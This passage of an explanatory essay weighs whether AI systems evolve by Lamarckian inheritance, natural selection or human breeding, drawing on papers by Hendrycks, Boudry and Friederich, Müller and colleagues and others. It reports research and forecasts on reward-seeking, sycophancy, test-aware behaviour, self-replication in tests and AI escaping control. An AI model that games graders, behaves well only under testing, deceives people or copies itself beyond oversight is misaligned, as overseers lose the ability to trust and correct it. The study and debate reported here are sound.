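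A student does not necessarily inherit its teacher's mistakes. Hinton described an experiment in which he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with wrong labels on half of the training examples. The network's error rate fell to 5 per cent or less because the correct labels formed a consistent pattern. Consistent errors are more dangerous, as another of Hinton's examples shows. If a model that is good at mathematics is trained to give wrong answers, he said, it keeps its mathematical ability but learns that wrong answers are acceptable and starts giving them on other subjects too. A student trained on a teacher's outputs can therefore inherit a general tendency that nobody meant to pass on.

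### Human text as the inheritance

Pre-training, the first and longest stage in building a language model, mostly uses text written by people. Estep argues that this stage is analogous to Lamarckian inheritance. Words and phrases that people use frequently also appear frequently in the training text, so they become part of the model's structure. This resembles Lamarck's laws of use and inheritance, except that people acquire the habits and a machine inherits them.

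The analogy is reasonable if the parent is human culture as a whole, because a newly trained model has arithmetic, grammar and medical facts that people needed centuries to work out. But the analogy does not show that one AI system inherits from another. A company could train ten models in succession from random weights on the same human text, and the tenth would have inherited nothing from the other nine.

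Estep also suggests that pre-training loosely fits the Baldwin effect, because what people have learned becomes a kind of innate knowledge in the model. This comparison is weaker, because pre-training puts learned content directly into the weights, whereas in the Baldwin effect offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. A closer parallel would be a process that selected network designs for how quickly they learned and then discarded what each network had learned.

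Estep's more useful point is that an AI can store inherited information in the same system that learns, whereas animals keep it in DNA, separate from the brain. The knowledge an AI starts with can come from people, other AI systems or both.

Some of this inheritance now also comes through program code. Estep reports that by May 2026 the language model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added at Anthropic, the company that develops it, while engineers mainly directed and reviewed the work. Farmer and Belin had expected control over the genome to move from people to their products in a similar way. Some agents now edit their own code, though people still set the direction at Anthropic.

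### The barrier between use and training

The main objection to the Lamarckian view is that most of this inheritance takes place during training, whereas AI systems do their work after training, when their weights usually stay fixed. One copy of a model may spend an hour with an engineer finding out why a machine keeps failing, but the next version will descend from weights the company has stored, not from the copy that talked to the engineer.

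This resembles Weismann's division between germ cells and somatic cells. The stored weights correspond to the germ line, and the working copies correspond to the body, whose experience is lost when it dies. On this comparison, AI systems inherit what they learn in training but not what they learn while in use.

The resemblance is incomplete, because Weismann knew of no route by which a pianist's practice could reach the germ cells. An AI company has an obvious route: it can save conversations, where users permit this, and train the next model on them. The obstacles are mostly cost and caution. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the expense of training equipment, the risk of catastrophic forgetting and the need to repeat safety tests after every update. According to the paper, many deployed agents as of July 2026 were in practice as capable on their last day as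 on their first.

*In-Cell Learning* (August 2026) treats outdated tests as the biggest drawback of changing a model's weights. By the time people depend on a model, it has benchmark results, safety reviews and sometimes outside approval, all of which become out of date if its weights change. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights in use while the released file stays the same. It supports the proposal with one mathematical proof and six sets of measurements, but one step in its argument remains unresolved. Even if the method works, someone who copies only the released file will receive none of the later learning, so the barrier would still separate the working model from its descendants.

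### Notes and skills

The other way around the barrier is to leave the weights alone and save what an agent learns as text. Tablan and colleagues tested this with Spark, their company's memory system. The agent attempted each of 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank four times. After each attempt, it wrote a note in the form of a short rule stating what to do in a particular situation. Spark filtered out harmful or worthless notes and merged duplicates, without any human editing. The agent could always search about 700 bank policy documents, so any improvement had to come from the notes.

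The researchers tried two kinds of feedback with Mistral Large, an open-weight model. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the figure was 2.6 times. With the second kind of feedback, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

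The notes also worked across models. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from reading notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude gained 6.6 from Mistral's. A copied note is identical to the original, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *MemCollab*, in which one model's notes sometimes made another perform worse than it did with no notes, because they mixed knowledge of the task with the first model's habits.

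The gains may overstate how much the agent learned, because it faced the same 97 tasks again and, in the second condition, had already received the right answer after a failure. Some of its later successes may show only that it could look up a solution, not that it could apply what it had learned to a new problem. The improvement from success-or-failure feedback is smaller but more informative, because nobody gave the agent the answer. Real feedback is also less reliable than the benchmark's automatic verdict, and an agent that accepts a mistaken correction will pass it on to every other agent that reads its notes.

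Several other research systems store what an agent learns in skill files, which the agent can revise after each job. *Trace2Skill*, for example, combines records of many attempts into a single document of instructions, and reports that skills built with one model were useful to other models. In such a system, the agent proposes what to pass on, while the people who run the system decide which agents can read it and can delete any part of it.

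By the second half of 2026, an agent could pass on what it had learned in use without any change to its weights. In this respect it was more like a person than like Lamarck's giraffe, because its built-in abilities stayed fixed while its discoveries went into external notes. If someone deletes the notes, the agent returns to its level at release.

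## The view that selection among copies still drives AI

Several biologists and AI researchers think that natural selection determines which notes, models and habits become common, even if AI systems inherit what they learn. Being useful isn't enough to make something common, since an agent can write a useful note that no other agent reads, and a company can train a good model that hardly anyone uses. In their view, learning supplies new variants, and traits that lead people or machines to copy a variant will spread, whether or not they are good for people.

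### Replicators and memes

The argument goes back to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which proposed that evolution by selection needs only a replicator, and that genes are the kind that happened to arise on Earth. A successful replicator lasts a long time, makes many copies and copies itself accurately. Dawkins suggested that human culture contains another kind of replicator, which he named the meme. Memes, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of building arches, pass from brain to brain by imitation.

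A meme can spread without benefiting the people who carry it. A chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who sends on ten copies, and bad luck to anyone who doesn't, can circulate for decades without affecting anyone's luck. Memes seem to copy less accurately than genes, as Dawkins acknowledged, because people often change an idea when they repeat it. Critics also doubt that culture divides into separate units.

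A file of model weights avoids both difficulties, since it has clear boundaries and every copy is identical. By Dawkins's criteria it is a better replicator than a tune. But people copy the file because of what the model does when it runs, so selection has to act through the model's behaviour.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known version of the case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He based the first claim on Lewontin's three conditions, which he called variation, retention and differential fitness.

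Hendrycks expected variation because companies, armies and private users want different things and will customise general models to get them. He thought a world of many agents was more likely than one in which a single all-powerful system appears almost overnight. So far he has been right, although many customised versions descend from a few companies' models, so they may differ less than one would expect from their number.

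Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks counted copying, imitation and the reuse of designs, data and training environments as forms of retention. A model can therefore meet this condition without inheriting anything another model has learned, so his argument does not depend on whether AI evolution is Lamarckian.

Differential fitness means that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks used the example of web browsers. Microsoft kept Internet Explorer in use partly by preventing people from removing it, but users moved to faster and safer browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now offers a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. AI models also spread unequally, and rivals imitate the successful ones.

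All three conditions can be observed, but the claim that selection will make AI selfish is a forecast. Hendrycks defined selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for instance, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Part of the conclusion is therefore true almost by definition, but the more alarming part is a prediction that AI systems will come to deceive people and resist control.

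Hendrycks described several ways this could happen. Customers choose assistants that seem useful, so an assistant that exaggerates its usefulness can be chosen more often. Trainers reward answers they believe to be true, which can teach a model to repeat their mistakes. A system that a company depends on every day is harder to switch off than one it barely uses, so it is likely to last longer. And an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option available to an agent told "don't break the law", plus some others.

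These mechanisms depend on what the people choosing can see and will tolerate. Internet Explorer benefited for years from being hard to remove, but it lost once users had something better. Hendrycks's historical evidence is also indirect. He pointed out that people could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas later systems taught themselves in ways their makers do not fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that any of these systems spread by deceiving people. Hendrycks called his story of companies handing power to ever more selfish agents hypothetical, and he accepted that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives it.

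### Selection and inherited learning in one equation

Hendrycks also appealed to the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in an individual, *w* is the number of copies that individual leaves divided by the average number, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between the individual and its copies. The covariance, Cov, measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term averages the changes that occur during transmission, weighted by number of copies.

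Suppose two assistants are equally common, and one flatters its users in 20 per cent of conversations and the other in 60 per cent, for an average of 40 per cent. If people copy the second three times as often and the copies are exact, selection raises the average to 50 per cent in the next generation. If developers also train every copy to flatter users 15 percentage points less, this change during transmission lowers the average to 35 per cent.

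Inherited learning is part of the transmission term, which can outweigh selection, as it does in this example. The equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic, so researchers cannot use it to determine which traits help AI systems spread.

### Selection inside training

Researchers have measured selection most directly in the training of a single model, whose possible answers are the competing variants. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's probability is like a variant's share of a population. A trait common among high-scoring answers can therefore spread even if it doesn't affect the score.

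*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for this process, with *w* as the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. If a trait is visible in the text, a given answer has the same amount of that trait whichever version of the model wrote it. The transmission term is then zero, and selection accounts for the whole change in the trait's average.

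They first checked this in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but they gave some answers an irrelevant trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. When none of the answers had the trait, it could not spread.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The model earned a reward only for the right answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. After 100 updates, each using 16 new questions, the researchers tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time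 followed almost all of the wrong ones.

Rewarding correct answers spread the habit of following suggestions, partly because a model that couldn't do the sum did better by copying the suggestion than by guessing. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while the suggestion was right half the time.

The Price estimates closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured. But their calculation uses the updated model's probabilities, so it explains a change after it has happened. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation for predicting changes beforehand. In this equation, as in population genetics, a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is and how much better than average it scores. The developers fitted one constant to a single training run, then predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Their predictions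 had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The reward rises fastest when a model's answers differ most in score, and it stops rising when they all score the same. Hendrycks cites a similar theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking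 reward for its own sake.

To see why, suppose a developer divides 100,000 training attempts equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 chances to earn a reward, but it would have only 100 if there were 1,000 kinds. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader scores highly can earn a reward on all 100,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

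The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on its training. Neither experiment directly tested the prediction about variety.

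Selection in training also acts on a model's behaviour rather than its motives. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts that a pattern of thought will spread to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, while also accounting for how likely the pattern was initially. A coding agent that wants to help its user and one that only wants to pass the tests may write the same program. In that case the reward cannot favour either motive, and their initial probabilities matter more.

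These experiments show that selection can spread traits nobody intended to reward, but not that such traits help a finished model spread from one company or computer to another. Whether they do depends on who or what controls copying after training.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative models, agents and robots.

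They distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Population-based training fits this description, since people choose the score. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. If agents could earn money online, rent computers and start new copies of themselves, those that earned more than they cost would multiply without anyone having to approve their methods.

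The distinction affects which traits spread. A breeder can remove a fast-copying system that behaves badly, whereas in an ecosystem fast copying is itself the advantage. But a breeder's control depends on the quality of the breeder's tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to prevent self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, so they passed the test and went on copying quickly elsewhere.

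Müller and colleagues argue that evolvable AI could change faster than living things because it would not depend on random mutation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, such systems could inherit acquired traits, improve themselves by design, and take in ready-made parts. A commentary in Stuff compares the last of these to horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism gains genes from another that is not its parent. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance this way. A language model might similarly identify a function it needed to survive and replicate, find code for it, and add that code to itself.

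Some of this already happens, since agents install software and load skills that others have written. But they normally do so to complete a task for a user, not to reproduce. An open ecosystem of AI systems that sustain and copy themselves without people remains a forecast. To prevent one, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has objected that AI is still domesticated, and Müller and colleagues have published a reply.

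Szathmáry warned that if control failed, the result could be a new "major transition" in evolution, with AI replacing or dominating humans. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions, rare changes such as the origin of many-celled organisms, in a 1995 book. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of them in nearly four billion years.

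### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

In a 2025 paper in the same journal, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed a different major transition, arguing that humans and AI could one day combine to function as a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants, and calls the idea speculative.

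In such a cell, the descendants of one of the microbes are now mitochondria, which supply much of the cell's energy. A mitochondrion can't live independently, and it passes to new cells when its host cell divides, so whatever helps the cell reproduce usually helps the mitochondrion too. People and AI systems already depend on each other to some extent, but they don't reproduce together. A woman who uses the same assistant for 20 years doesn't pass it on to her children at birth, and the company that owns the model can copy it, change it or withdraw it whether or not she has children. Selection could act on the pair only if particular people and AI systems left descendants together, and some pairs left more than others.

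## The view that AI is bred and designed by people

People decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. Several writers therefore think that neither natural selection nor Lamarckian inheritance describes AI well. Nobody chooses which wild wolves reproduce, and Lamarck's giraffes pass on longer necks without a breeder choosing them. But an AI developer may train 20 versions of a model, keep one, and then replace it with a new design because an engineer has had a better idea.

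The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), compare AI development with the history of aircraft, whose designers relied partly on trial and error and partly on an understanding of physics. Neither selection among propeller planes nor anything those planes acquired in flight explains the jet engine. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, on which Hendrycks based his argument, but they think one can infer little from this about which traits will spread.

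### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 scheme, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. He rates populations on several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy their traits, whether only specialised cells reproduce, whether small changes in a trait have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Most animal populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include empires, which may outgrow their rivals because they are better organised but have no distinct offspring, and most computer viruses, which make many copies of themselves but never mutate.

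AI differs from clear cases of natural selection in several ways. Digital copying is almost free of errors, so most new variants have to come from another source, usually designers. Designers can also make large changes at once, whereas genetic changes are mostly small. AI companies also borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. This last difference matters least, because bacteria also exchange genes and still evolve by natural selection.

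Boudry and Friederich think foresight matters most. It affects variation, because a developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can give it more mathematics to learn from instead of trying changes at random. It also affects selection. A developer can reject the highest-scoring version for lying to its testers, whereas natural selection favors traits that help now even if they will cause trouble later. They consider foresight in selection more important, since a breeder can steer a population even if all the variation is random.

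Hendrycks knew about the distinction between natural and artificial selection but set it aside because both meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree that both do, but they object that the evidence for selection producing selfishness comes from wild organisms, so it can't support a prediction about organisms or machines that people breed.

People also select with varying degrees of foresight. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Much of the selection among AI systems may be unconscious in this sense. For example, users who prefer an assistant that flatters them could unintentionally make assistants less honest.

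### Dogs and other domesticated species

Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least prevent it from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. Fighting dogs show that the outcome depends on what breeders want. Similarly, an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, so a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

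By Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness, even a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish, because they spread by producing floppy ears that people find appealing. Boudry and Friederich accept that this is technically correct, but calling the genes selfish adds nothing to the simpler explanation that people like floppy ears.

Their test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, since companies decide which models to develop and release. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that AI could become tamer than any farm animal. Cattle still struggle at slaughter because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation they inherited from wild ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, but language models learn from text by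 people who want to stay alive, so they may reproduce some of the same behaviour without having evolved it.

Biologists disagree about whether human control is the right test of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, report that between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. The dog example therefore fits pedigree breeds better than dogs in general. Lord and colleagues instead call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment that people create. By this definition, body lice are domestic because they need human clothes.

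Under this definition, an AI agent that copied itself across rented computers without permission would still be domestic, because it would depend on machines and electricity that people supply. By Boudry and Friederich's test, the same agent would have gone feral. An organism can depend on people without being under their control. The lice would die out without people, but nobody decides which ones breed.

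### Going feral

An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and resumes breeding on its own. The evidence doesn't support the old belief that feral animals simply turn back into their wild ancestors. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) reviewed it in *Getting Back to Nature* and found that feral roosters are more aggressive and more wary of predators than domestic ones. Dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs and have been feral for at least 3,000 years, have larger brains than dogs of similar size, but most other feral mammals show no change in brain size. Some weedy rice in the United States has regained the ability to scatter its seeds, but through genes other than the one best known for its role in domestication.

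Gering and colleagues also suspect that traits people selected for production, such as fast growth and high fertility, often help feral populations. The same could be true of AI, because the skills customers pay for, such as writing programs and operating computers, would also be useful to an escaped system. The animal evidence can't show how quickly such a system would lose its docility, because researchers have rarely separated what feral animals learn from what they inherit, and many have compared feral animals with domestic ones from a population other than the one they descended from.

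Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power or money over many generations. They add that an escaped system would not necessarily evolve blindly, because an intelligent one might plan its own changes. According to Boudry, writing the paper led him to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously and made Friederich less worried about them, though Friederich remained concerned about other dangers from AI.

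### Whether competition undermines breeding

Even if every company wants a safe product, competition might produce something that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer this with examples from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

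Both examples involve harm that outsiders can notice and trace to a cause. A plane crash is in the news within hours, whereas someone who enjoys an assistant's flattery may never find out that its advice was poor. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may be unable to list in advance every way it could fail, and engineers don't fully understand how the networks work.

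They answer the second problem by pointing out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But they also mention that potato varieties have turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Nobody selected for the poison, and it made the potatoes dangerous to eat without making them selfish. Their argument is therefore a good one against the claim that competition will breed selfish AI, but a weaker reason to think that breeding is safe.

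### The conditions for cumulative selection

Another argument against the Darwinian view doesn't depend on breeders. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) responded to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much pressure there would be, and used the Price equation to argue that competition alone is not enough for selection to accumulate. Traits must also vary together with reproduction, and descendants must keep them.

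Corporations compete, sometimes fail and occasionally create new companies. But a new company may not closely resemble its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its executives, who can't be copied. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, selection can't build on earlier changes. DNA copying makes only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a useful gene can last long enough to spread. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it start spreading.

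Yudkowsky also compared selection with design in bits of information. If half of all companies go bankrupt in each generation, selection adds at most one bit per generation, whereas a person can make a single change that takes thousands of bits to describe. Similarly, a developer who trains 1,000 versions of an AI model and keeps the best one gains about ten bits from the choice, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 options. The program code that people and their tools wrote for all 1,000 versions contains far more information.

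His other example was nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. They could copy their instructions accurately enough to evolve but might not vary enough. If their makers encrypted the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambled everything, mutants would not work. The devices might also use up all available material within a few generations. Evolution would then stop, because it needs frequent deaths to make room for new individuals.

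Yudkowsky concluded by listing conditions that together allow selection to build complex adaptations. AI models companies have released meet some of them.

| Condition | Released AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entities that replicate | Met, although people normally start the copying. |
| Substantial variation in traits | Met between different models, but copies of the same weights are identical. |
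| Substantial variation in reproduction | Met, because some models spread far more widely than others. |
| A lasting link between traits and reproduction | Partly met. Useful models spread, but price and marketing also matter, and customers' needs change. |
| Accurate inheritance over many generations | Partly met. Copies are exact, but a developer can start again with a new design and random weights. |
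| Frequent births of a large share of the population | Met, because developers often replace their models. |
| Many repetitions of all this | Not met, because lines of models are still short. |

The last condition makes the biggest difference. A company that released two main models a year would need 384 years to produce 768 generations. Training methods that copy and alter networks can produce generations much faster, and so can agents that rewrite one another's notes, but people usually choose the score or the task. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, meets the conditions without a breeder. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that Tierra has produced parasites and evolutionary arms races, but only inside a sandbox isolated from other computers.

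A reader's comment below Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can have dramatic effects without building anything complex. If a single error disabled the off switch in one self-copying device, its descendants could multiply without limit after one round of selection. The point is stronger for AI agents, which already have complex abilities from training and would not need hundreds of generations to evolve them. Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore a good guide to whether evolution could create capable AI systems, but not to whether capable systems could spread out of control.

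### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the comparison with domestication in their paper on evolvable AI. Breeders mostly chose traits that don't affect how easily people can control an animal, such as coat colour. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry responded in the *Brooms* essay, which also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in a shorter letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the three researchers had overstated how close it was.

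Boudry pointed out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control, which shows that ability in one field doesn't bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to a company's computers can do much more damage if it does something its owner didn't intend.

The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think that selection by so many users looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to crop breeding in the Middle Ages, when thousands of farmers worked without a central plan. Because breeders want different things, AI systems are less likely to all evolve in the same direction. Some breeders will have bad intentions, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive. Boudry fairly attributes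 the resulting harm to people and not to blind evolution, though this doesn't reduce the harm.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong because breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour, and those tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses and its developer tests it 10,000 times, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the developer will see no failures. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

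Boudry accepted in *What Does AI Want?* that testing will probably remain limited to outward behaviour, but replied that this was true of all breeding until recently. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a dog with an unexpected temper can bite only the people around it, while a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy from the day of release.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, such as making copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. Boudry thinks that current language models only appear to deceive. In biology, deception helps an organism survive or reproduce, as misleading wing markings do for a moth. A released model gains no such benefit. It has learned from human writing how a deceptive character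 would behave, and companies retrain models that behave this way.

Boudry's argument is weaker before release, when a company decides which version to keep. The company could choose a version that behaves well only during tests over an honest one with visible faults, much as Ofria's self-copying programs survived by slowing down in the test environment. Boudry and Friederich considered a selfish system that hides its motives to pass. They replied that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers selecting against it. But hidden faults can cause harm even if they didn't build up in this way.

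Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objected that this ignores the harm done by going without a technology. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, and says this opposition led to tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but doubts that experts in machine learning are necessarily experts on what it means for a system to have goals.

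As evidence that the threat is close, Müller and colleagues cited tests in which AI systems had already copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions. They acknowledged that this behavior did not result from evolution, but said it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Copying meets only one of Yudkowsky's conditions. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to survive outside the test, differ in ways that affected how fast they spread, and pass on those differences.

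### Measuring evolvability

A second letter in the journal proposed a way to find out how close a given system is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepted the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thought regulators could not use it without measurable criteria. They suggested assessing a whole system, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

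- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to produce variation, for example by rewriting its instructions or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to an outside environment through web browsers, cloud computers, robots or the procedures of an institution.

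The bank's customer-service agent, for instance, had lasting memory and a source of variation, and its software filtered the notes it saved after each task. But it could not start new copies of itself, so it lacked the first property. A much less capable agent that could rent computers and install itself on them might be a greater evolutionary risk. Rana and Singh want assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

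Rana and Singh also proposed that developers of high-impact agents keep records of each system's ancestry, covering its prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and if they could revoke its variants and had tested that it would shut down. Most of these rules are yes-or-no, and Rana and Singh did not set numerical limits on variation or the number of generations, so regulators would still need experiments to set them.

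Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that imperfect attempts to stop it would favour the systems best at evading control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, but thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues fear a catastrophe and think the conditions for it could arise soon. They also doubt that people can safely breed increasingly capable systems in the meantime, whereas Boudry sees companies' efforts to correct unwanted behaviour as evidence that domestication is working.

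## Is "Lamarckian" the right word for culture and AI?

People who agree on what happens when a developer copies a model's weights can still disagree about whether to call it Lamarckian. Social scientists have argued about the word for decades because many of them apply it to culture. Their debate helps show how much of the disagreement over AI is about wording.

### Gould's claim about culture

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called culture Lamarckian in a 1987 magazine column about the QWERTY keyboard. According to Baskerville's *Icons of Repute* (2007), Gould thought biological evolution was a bad analogy for cultural change because culture changes much faster, its lines of descent join when cultures borrow from one another, whereas animal species rarely merge once they have separated, and culture is Lamarckian. In a passage quoted in McGettigan's *Evolution 2.0*, Gould explained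 that people hand their useful discoveries directly to the next generation by teaching and writing, whereas genetic change comes mainly from natural selection acting on undirected variation.

This contrast combines two claims, that changes are directed and that they are inherited, and either can be true without the other. A scribe may make a copying error that readers like and later scribes reproduce, so people inherit a change that nobody intended. If an engineer designs a better valve and dies without telling anyone, the change was directed but nobody inherits it.

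Baskerville sided with Gould and urged economists to adopt Lamarck's model, partly because markets and institutions don't breed or die as organisms do. She suspected that economists preferred Darwin because of his reputation. In one index of social science journals, she counted 719 citations of Darwin and 11 of Lamarck between 1995 and 1998. But the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already called their 1982 theory of how firms change "unabashedly Lamarckian".

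In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) name Friedrich Hayek and Herbert Simon among the social scientists who used the word "Lamarckian", and complain that few people who use it say precisely what they mean. The philosopher John Wilkins had found three meanings in use: that offspring inherit acquired traits, that evolution leads to greater complexity, and that will or choice drives change. Lamarck did not emphasise will, but his hostile critic Georges Cuvier attributed that idea to him. Farmer and Belin's giraffe, which redesigns its calf on purpose, is Lamarckian only in this third sense.

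### Learning as infection

David Hull, a philosopher of biology, objected in 1982 that people who learn from one another don't inherit acquired traits. He thought learning an idea was more like catching an infection.

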